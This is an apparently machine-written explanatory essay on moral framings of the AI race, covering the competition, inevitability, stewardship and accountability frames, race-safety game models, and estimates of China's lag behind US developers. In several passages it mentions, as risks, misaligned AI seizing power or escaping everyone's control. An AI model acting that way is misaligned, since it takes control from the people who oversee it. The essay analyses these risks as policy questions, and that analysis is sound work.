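# Moral framings of the race to develop advanced AI

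## Four moral frames and the race they describe

The race to develop advanced AI is the competition among companies and among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Several of the companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Some also aim for superintelligence, which would far exceed people at that work. Supporters expect cures for diseases and faster economic growth. Critics, some of whom have worked at the companies, fear cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and systems that their makers cannot control.

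Four moral arguments about the race to develop advanced AI keep recurring: that one's own side must win, that nobody can stop the race, that careful developers should lead it, and that the public should control it. Each is a frame, a way of presenting an issue that already implies much of the judgment about it.

### What a frame is

The term "framing" comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (easier to notice, understand or remember) in a text. A full frame includes a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, in which reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.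 One sentence can include several of these elements, and many texts include fewer than all four.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the 1991 war with Iraq, American politicians and reporters debated whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, but rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A debate over how fast a company should train its next model can similarly leave out whether anyone should train it. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the text's readers.

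### Two races

"The AI race" refers to two contests, and speakers switch between them. Companies compete for customers, capital and researchers (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*), while the United States and China compete for strategic advantage.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In late 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, judges that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI trail them. The order among the leaders depends on the measure. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reported that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index. Pejic, who looked at finances and distribution, thought the contest had narrowed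 to Anthropic and Google. All three leaders released new flagship models within ten days that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This estimate is secondhand and comes from an interested party, but it gives a sense of the scale of both gaps.

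Rival companies can also find it easier than rival states to agree on slowing down, at least in words. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within days, but governments did not. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recorded that President Trump refused and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to shut China out of AI governance.

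Distinguishing the race between countries from the race between companies also resolves an apparent contradiction. A columnist complained in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. Amodei's answer, as reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), is that tighter export controls would preserve the national lead, which would give companies room to work more carefully. He wants to use America's lead over China to slow the race between companies, though China might not accept this passively.

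### The four frames

Under the competition frame, a developer's strategy is good if it gains ground on a rival and bad if it loses ground. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September 2026 on a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive put on speaker for a conference audience, The Indian Express reported. All of Entman's jobs for a frame are implicit in the remark. The problem is falling behind, the cause is China (helped by anyone who would slow American firms), the outcome to condemn is defeat, and the remedy is fewer restrictions.

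Others object to the rivalry itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", in which rivals cut safety work because each fears that the other will. The critic Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei but agrees with him on this point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share as a recipe for the worst outcomes. Trump concludes from a rival's closeness that America should hurry, while Karpf concludes that government should change the incentives. These views don't quite contradict each other, since Trump means the race between states and Karpf means the race between companies.

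Speakers who use the inevitability frame treat advanced AI as certain to be built and conclude that refusing to build it changes nothing. The argument rests on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given person or company did not. Amodei makes a partial version of this argument in his September essay, where he writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His version is partial because he thinks people can still choose how fast and in what way to build it. The Financial Express editorial *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) concludes that because the race "may be impossible to stop", governments must make it safer through regulation. Karpf rejects the premise: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable."

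According to the stewardship frame, careful developers should be at the frontier because less careful ones would otherwise lead. This is Anthropic's founding argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and copy good practices to win back the recruits those practices attract. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that although leading gives a company more influence over the others, it also accelerates the field.

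Critics focus on that concession. Zvi Mowshowitz judged the steward by its own standard in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objecting that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, that this induces others to run both races, and that Anthropic's "top" is still far from adequate. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued instead that the rules Amodei favours would burden newcomers and protect established companies, including his own.

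That complaint belongs partly to the public accountability frame, whose users ask who authorised the developers to impose the risk and whom they must answer to. When Amodei published his second essay in November, Representative Greg Casar of Texas replied that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

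Casar demands a mandate from the unelected people who build dangerous systems, and the same demand can be made of those who want to restrict them. The Indian Express reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused parts of the AI safety movement of giving a small group with claimed expertise the authority to restrict everyone else. It also reported that Jack Dorsey, who once ran Twitter, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that would leave incumbent laboratories in control of the frontier.

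### Three kinds of claim

One sentence from Amodei's November essay draws on most of these frames. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. The sentence contains three kinds of claims.

The argument for continuing to develop advanced AI rests on three kinds of claims. The claims about the present are that authoritarian states are trying to build advanced AI and are close enough to succeed. The counterfactual claims are about what would happen otherwise, for instance that if democracies paused, those states would continue and get there first. The moral claim is that an authoritarian lead would be bad enough to justify accepting the risks of continuing.

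A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree that Chinese developers trail by less than a year but doubt that they would keep up the same speed without an American leader to chase. Someone else might accept both factual claims but hold that a company may not do a dangerous thing merely because another company would. A frame tends to obscure the fact that these claims are separate, so a listener who finds the factual ones plausible accepts the moral one too.

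### One decision under each frame

Suppose a company is ready to train a model much larger than its last, but its safety tests need three more months. Its nearest American rival is two months behind, and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind. Should the company start training now?

A director who thinks in terms of competition will want to know whether the race is between companies or between countries. If the company waits and nobody else changes plans, the rival finishes a month ahead of it, and the American lead over China shrinks from eight months to six. The delay would lose the company first place but affect the country's position rather little, so a director who cites China as the reason to start at once is using the larger stakes of the national race to justify a commercial decision. An opponent of starting would point to the same two-month gap and say that the rival is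 probably skipping tests too, for the same reason.

A believer in inevitability thinks the larger model is coming anyway, so waiting changes nothing. On these numbers, if the company waits three months, the model arrives two months later. The claim would be true only if those two months were useless for safety. It also assumes that the rival ignores the delay. A rival that felt less pressure might slow down as well, or it might see an opening and speed up.

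Stewardship can support either choice. The company may think its own engineers are more careful than the rival's and start now to stay in front, but finishing its tests was part of what made it the careful company. It could instead wait, say publicly why, and hope that customers, recruits and eventually the rival respond. The choice depends on whether a careful developer influences others more by being ahead or by setting an example. That is a counterfactual question, and the company has every incentive to fool itself about the answer.

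In terms of public accountability, the directors are the wrong people to decide, because those who would bear the risk had no say in appointing them. Amodei's proposed legislation would move some of the decision outside the company. According to InfoCom, it would require companies to assess risks before internal training as well as before release, and training could be blocked if capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Casar's ban would decide the question earlier if the model were powerful enough. A critic who shares Dorsey's view would ask whether the rule leaves smaller developers any way to enter the field.

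Anthropic faced a similar decision in autumn 2026. It moved the pretraining of its next frontier model (the first and usually the largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, he called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race and was prepared to extend the delay if the work was unfinished in January. An admirer will see a steward giving up time to set an example, but Casar's reply applies equally, because a company that chooses a delay can also cancel it.

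### What people expect the technology to do

The four frames leave out large differences in what people expect to happen if their country loses. Two senators can both insist that America must win, one because she expects the loser to be conquered and the other because he worries about exports. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted experts by this kind of expectation in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

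Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain power over everyone else. They think that once AI takes over AI research, a small lead will keep growing until the leader can build weapons that cheaply neutralise an opponent's defences. Adherents of the extinction doctrine share most of that forecast about speed and power but deny that the winner could control what it had built, so they expect humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect slower, less extreme change, in which AI takes over much human work, perhaps with mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, but no state overwhelms the rest and humanity survives.

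The frames differ mainly over how transformative AI will be and how soon, and over whether anyone can control it. In the invented case, a government adviser who believed in dominance would see the two months lost in the race with China as a serious danger. Someone who expects extinction would probably say that three months of tests cannot make such a model safe, and would oppose training it in January as much as in October. Someone who expects replacement would see the choice as an ordinary decision about product safety.

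Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts fit more than one category. One of their examples is Amodei, who expects a lead in AI to bring lasting advantage but has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. Their paper is also advocacy, and ends by urging states to coordinate without waiting for experts to agree on the stakes. The doctrines also largely leave open who may decide. Two people who fear extinction can still disagree about whether to work at a careful developer or campaign for a ban.

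### What evidence can test

Claims about what is happening are the easiest to check. Researchers can compare model scores, release dates and computing capacity, and check whether a government is pursuing the goal its rivals attribute to it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as how rivals responded when one company waited, what happened to earlier technologies that states tried to restrain, and formal models of when racing erodes safety under stated assumptions.

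Measurement cannot settle what is right. Philosophers test moral claims on comparable cases, for example by asking whether a principle that excuses an AI developer would also excuse an arms dealer. Comparing developers' documents with their conduct can show whether they are consistent, since a company that claims to be a steward should sometimes let competitors get ahead when its safety work falls behind. Surveys and experiments can show whether a frame changes what people think, and text counts can show how often speakers use it, but a popular frame may still rest on a false claim about China.

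## The argument that the race must be won

People who say that America must win the AI race seldom spell out why that would justify running it. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. The first state to control AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to dominate the world.
2. The rival would use that advantage much worse than one's own state would.
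3. The rival will race whatever one's own state does.
4. So one's own state should race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument in similar steps in order to attack it. They count a state as racing if it makes AI decisions mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. They also separate a selfish version of the argument, in which a government wants to win only because it fears for its own citizens, from a moral version, in which it ought to win for everyone's sake. The moral version also requires showing that the government's victory would be much better for the world than its rival's.

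Even someone who accepts all three premises could reject the conclusion. If racing made it very likely that the winner would lose control of its AI, a state could agree that its rival is worse and is racing, and still have good reason to hold back. So the argument also depends on whether racing prevents more harm, by making a rival's victory less likely, than it adds through accidents and war.

### The case for winning

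Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The free world must prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks.

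Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the US-led coalition's lead of decades over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks it might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, then shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to fire.

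The doubtful step in the argument is from inventing a technology to equipping an army with it. The Gulf War coalition had spent years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner replies that robots will do the manufacturing too, and that early superintelligence might win by hacking alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that states will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

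Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory is that it might be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or mount a coup. A dictator with obedient robot forces, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would not need them and could rule indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes. This makes his argument more appealing to people who doubt that American values are superior. But the argument applies to any unaccountable ruler. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

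Aschenbrenner also thinks that winning is the safer course. He expects that developers may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, to make sure they can control it. In his view, a country could use a two-year lead to do this, but with a lead of only two months it would be too frightened of its rival to stop.

He considers a treaty fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking out of it first. He would rather democracies set safety rules from a position of strength. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits on weapons.

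Amodei proposed a related strategy, called "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny key equipment to its adversaries. It would use its military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits, adding members until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. A state that lost this race would still get something, and the loser's payoff matters a great deal in formal models of racing.

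### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of how a race erodes safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

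Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins and skipping precautions gains little, but if μ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

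Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

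*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, because a strong team can expect to win without taking them. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader cuts its precautions until the second team no longer thinks overtaking is worth the extra danger, which leaves the leader's safety equal to the gap divided by enmity (*e*). A leader who is 0.3 ahead keeps its safety at 0.3 when enmity is 1, and at 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

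With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Extra teams increase the risk in all of these cases, but Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams can be safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. This is because a weak team that cuts corners on safety is then less likely to win.

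"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described real teams as close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Leading developers now publish test scores and release models within days of one another. They still don't know how far away AGI is, but they know roughly where they stand relative to one another. This puts them closer to the more dangerous cases in the paper's model, where teams know their own capabilities or everyone's.

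The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead increases safety, but it also suggests that his argument could reduce safety if it persuades too well. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a country that comes to see a rival's victory as equal to extinction gets less safety from the same lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects.

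### How the view of the rival changes the game

An invented example with two states, A and B, shows how much the choice to race depends on what each thinks of the other. Each state either races or holds back. The chance of disaster is 10% if neither races, 30% if one does and 35% if both do. A state that races alone wins 80% of the time, and otherwise each wins half the time. A values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0.

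Suppose A dislikes B but values B's safe win at 0.6, compared with 1 for its own. If both hold back, there is a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and each is then equally likely to win, so A's expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72. If A races alone, its chance of winning if disaster is avoided rises to 80%, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 70%. The added risk outweighs the better odds of winning, and A's expected value drops to 0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.644. The table gives A's results for this case and for one in which A thinks B's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

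| | B's safe win is worth 0.6 to A | B's safe win is worth 0 to A |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| A races alone | 0.644 | 0.56 |
| B races alone | 0.476 | 0.14 |
| Both race | 0.52 | 0.325 |

If A values a win by B at 0, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B feels the same about A, both race and each gets 0.325, although each could have had 0.45 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it.

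If A and B each value the other's safe win at 0.6, each state's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. A does better by holding back if B holds back (an expected payoff of 0.72, against 0.644 for racing) and by racing if B races (0.52, against 0.476 for holding back). A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that B will too. With these risks, mutual restraint becomes stable once each state values the other's safe win at about 0.35 or more. Above about 0.79, a state should hold back even if its rival races.

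The game the two states are playing therefore depends on how each morally judges the other. A harsh judgement by either state is enough to stop the game from being a trust game. If Americans value a Chinese victory at 0.6 but China's leaders value an American victory at 0, China will race, and America's best response is to race as well.

Harsh judgements may still be right. If a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny, it would be foolish to pretend that it is worth 0.6. The risk of disaster also matters. If a lone racer caused disaster more than about 44% of the time, instead of 30%, holding back together would be stable even between states that saw each other's victory as worthless. Someone who thinks racing is that dangerous can consider the Chinese government monstrous and still want a deal with it.

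### When both sides would share the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that two rational states would rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to be worse off for it, and that a larger potential disaster would not deter them.

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π its AGI is aligned and brings a benefit *V*. With probability 1 − π it causes ruin, which costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

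- for the leader, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, −(1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

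Suppose π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The suicide region then runs from 20 to 120. If AGI is worth 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so each state hurries to be the leader. Raising *D* to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 but moves the upper limit to 1,020. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. A state that believes its own safety work is better than its rival's has even more reason to rush.

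The result depends on what happens to a state that waits. Tan compares deploying with coming second to a rival who deploys an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, holding back yields 0 for now instead of −30 and is the sensible choice. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. A 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which Tan discusses, starts earlier, when both states can still choose. In that model, restraint becomes stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan shows that the prospect of shared ruin does not deter a state whose rival will race regardless, but assumes that the rival will do so.

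It also matters who suffers when things go wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who skip precautions work faster and more cheaply but risk a setback that falls on them alone, and that the risk grows with the share of precautions they skip. This might describe a company whose faulty product ruins its own business. Such a developer has a reason to be careful, because its rival doesn't share the setback. Tan's assumption suits an AI that escapes everyone's control. Both kinds of failure are possible, and governments will regulate differently depending on which they expect.

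Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A developer could post a large deposit that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would take a deposit of twice *D*, which Tan concedes nobody could afford, but a smaller one would still help. States could also agree to share the prize. In the numerical example, giving the loser about 45% would keep either state from deploying until the expected benefits to both outweighed the risks to both. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores a similar arrangement for companies, using the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

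Amodei also proposes sharing the prize, though with countries that accept the coalition's leadership. Someone who believes the competition argument could object that nobody should give a dictatorship nearly half of such power. The loser would also have to trust the winner to keep sharing, even though the winner could dominate it.

Nobody has measured how likely a hurried AGI is to be safe, how bad ruin would be, or how much enmity there is between rivals. Modellers choose these numbers and work out what rational players would then do. Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants played a simplified race, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. This resembles the case in which weak teams take the risks, but volunteers in a game face very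 different pressures from a president.

### The costs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing even on many of its supporters' own assumptions. They start with the payoffs a supporter might assign, in which each state gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if only it races and 0 if only the other does. They then argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste makes several catastrophes more likely. A misaligned AI might seize power, a ruler might misuse an obedient one, or a frightened state might start a war to stop its rival. Society might break down under repeated shocks, or people might gradually hand control to machines to stay competitive. Alignment research mainly addresses the first danger. Preventing the others takes laws, treaties and institutions, which are slow to build.

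They think racing would also weaken alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that find a dangerous system are also of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to study, and that those systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this serious reply fairly, but it offers little help with the slower political work, since faster AI doesn't make legislatures deliberate faster.

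They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI might not dominate anyone. Dominance might require AI many generations ahead of a rival's, and the rival could prevent that lead by stealing the model's weights or sabotaging data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, a large gap might open, but it would also be more likely that no human controlled the result.

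With the new numbers, a state gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking they are right, but racing is still never worse in their table, and it is better (1 against 0) if the rival races. A defender of racing can make this point using only the order of the numbers, which is all that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider. Their case therefore depends on racing making the rival more likely to race.

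Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race between the United States and China into three kinds: being overtaken, going to war and losing control of the technology. At most one country can win, and a country willing to ignore safety might finish first. A defender of racing can answer that a country that doesn't race is even more likely to lose. That is true if the rival would have raced anyway, but it doesn't justify provoking a rival that otherwise wouldn't have raced.

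They also argue that the race could lead to war. Military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker power might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win a war. If one side seemed close to superintelligence, the other might attack first.

Rendall and colleagues admit reasons to doubt that the race would provoke a first strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. His point both helps and weakens the case for racing. If nuclear deterrence survives, there is less reason to fear a first strike, but also less reason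 to think that the winner would dominate the world.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger, and potentially the worst. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead would let America avoid this choice. Rendall and colleagues reply that America would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either disarm China or intimidate it into accepting American safety rules.

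American leaders would also have to want to use the lead to improve safety. Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 suggests that his administration does not want to. Anthropic postponed its next training run, but only by weeks, whereas Aschenbrenner had in mind a delay of about six months at the most dangerous stage.

### Whether the rival will race regardless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, and they take no position on whether a state with that certainty should race. Racing also gives the rival a reason to fear domination, and so may provoke it to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Rendall and colleagues, doubt that China is currently racing to AGI, which is a factual question that needs its own evidence.

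Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2024 that China had not yet made an all-out effort. He expected it to make one once AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous sums, because its leaders would then see what falling behind meant. If he is right, softer American language would change little, since American progress itself would provoke China. Only slower American development might help, but China could treat that as a chance to catch up.

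Critics of racing therefore need a way to influence a rival who is tempted to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study but worry that a mistaken strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. They also expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers work without huge data centres.

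Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements with inspections, and with penalties larger than the gain from cheating. Such agreements would address Aschenbrenner's worry about states breaking out of a treaty, if anyone could design the penalties. They acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals so far, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected to rule the world if it cheated successfully.

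A state can benefit from sharing alignment research even with a rival it doesn't trust. Rendall and colleagues recount that during the cold war the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States gained from this because it didn't want a Soviet weapon to go off without orders. For the same reason, neither the United States nor China should want the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in sharing what it learns about alignment. Even a state committed to winning the race could agree to this, provided that the research didn't also help its rival build more capable AI.

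## Measurements of the race between the United States and China

The argument for winning the race assumes that China is racing to AGI and would take the lead if the United States slowed down. American officials describe China both as far behind and as a rival that might win. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both statements can be right if China could catch up quickly.

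### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's published plans don't fit well with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing, which requires that reaching AGI first be a state's main aim in AI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the government to a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

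The Chinese government's conduct mostly matches its plans. Transformer found no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. Chinese developers also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. American private investment in AI totaled $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), which draws on Stanford University's AI Index.

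After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in January 2026, Beijing also told its AI companies to hold off buying them in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing may still be preparing for a longer race and want chips that America cannot withhold.

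Beijing has slowed its own companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the work of complying with those rules now concerns political and social content. So Beijing will accept delay to keep control of information, but it is less clear whether it would do the same to prevent an accident.

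The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. A Transformer article arguing that Americans have overstated the race acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, and would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not convinced its founder that language models and AGI were a good bet. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that American progress draws China into the race.

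The Chinese state helps these companies even if it doesn't share their goal. In 2017 it set out to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In an older interview with 80,000 Hours, Sihao Huang described the government as very much motivated by "winning" the technology race. According to Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. But power stations serve factories as well as data centres, and Wang thinks Beijing's explicit focus is on manufacturing.

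A focus on manufacturing does not rule out AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, a programme of industrial robots could be a route to AGI, though a very different one from OpenAI's.

On this evidence, some Chinese companies are racing to AGI but the Chinese government is not, at least in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense of racing. This weakens the claim that China will race regardless of what the United States does, though it doesn't show that Chinese developers would stop if American developers did.

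### The lead in months

Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on its capabilities index and finds how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, so an estimate depends partly on its date.

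Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at four to nine months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading Chinese models performed about as well as American-style closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's estimate had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In September Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Both groups compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the comparison is close to one between countries. In November Wang put the American lead at six to nine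 months.

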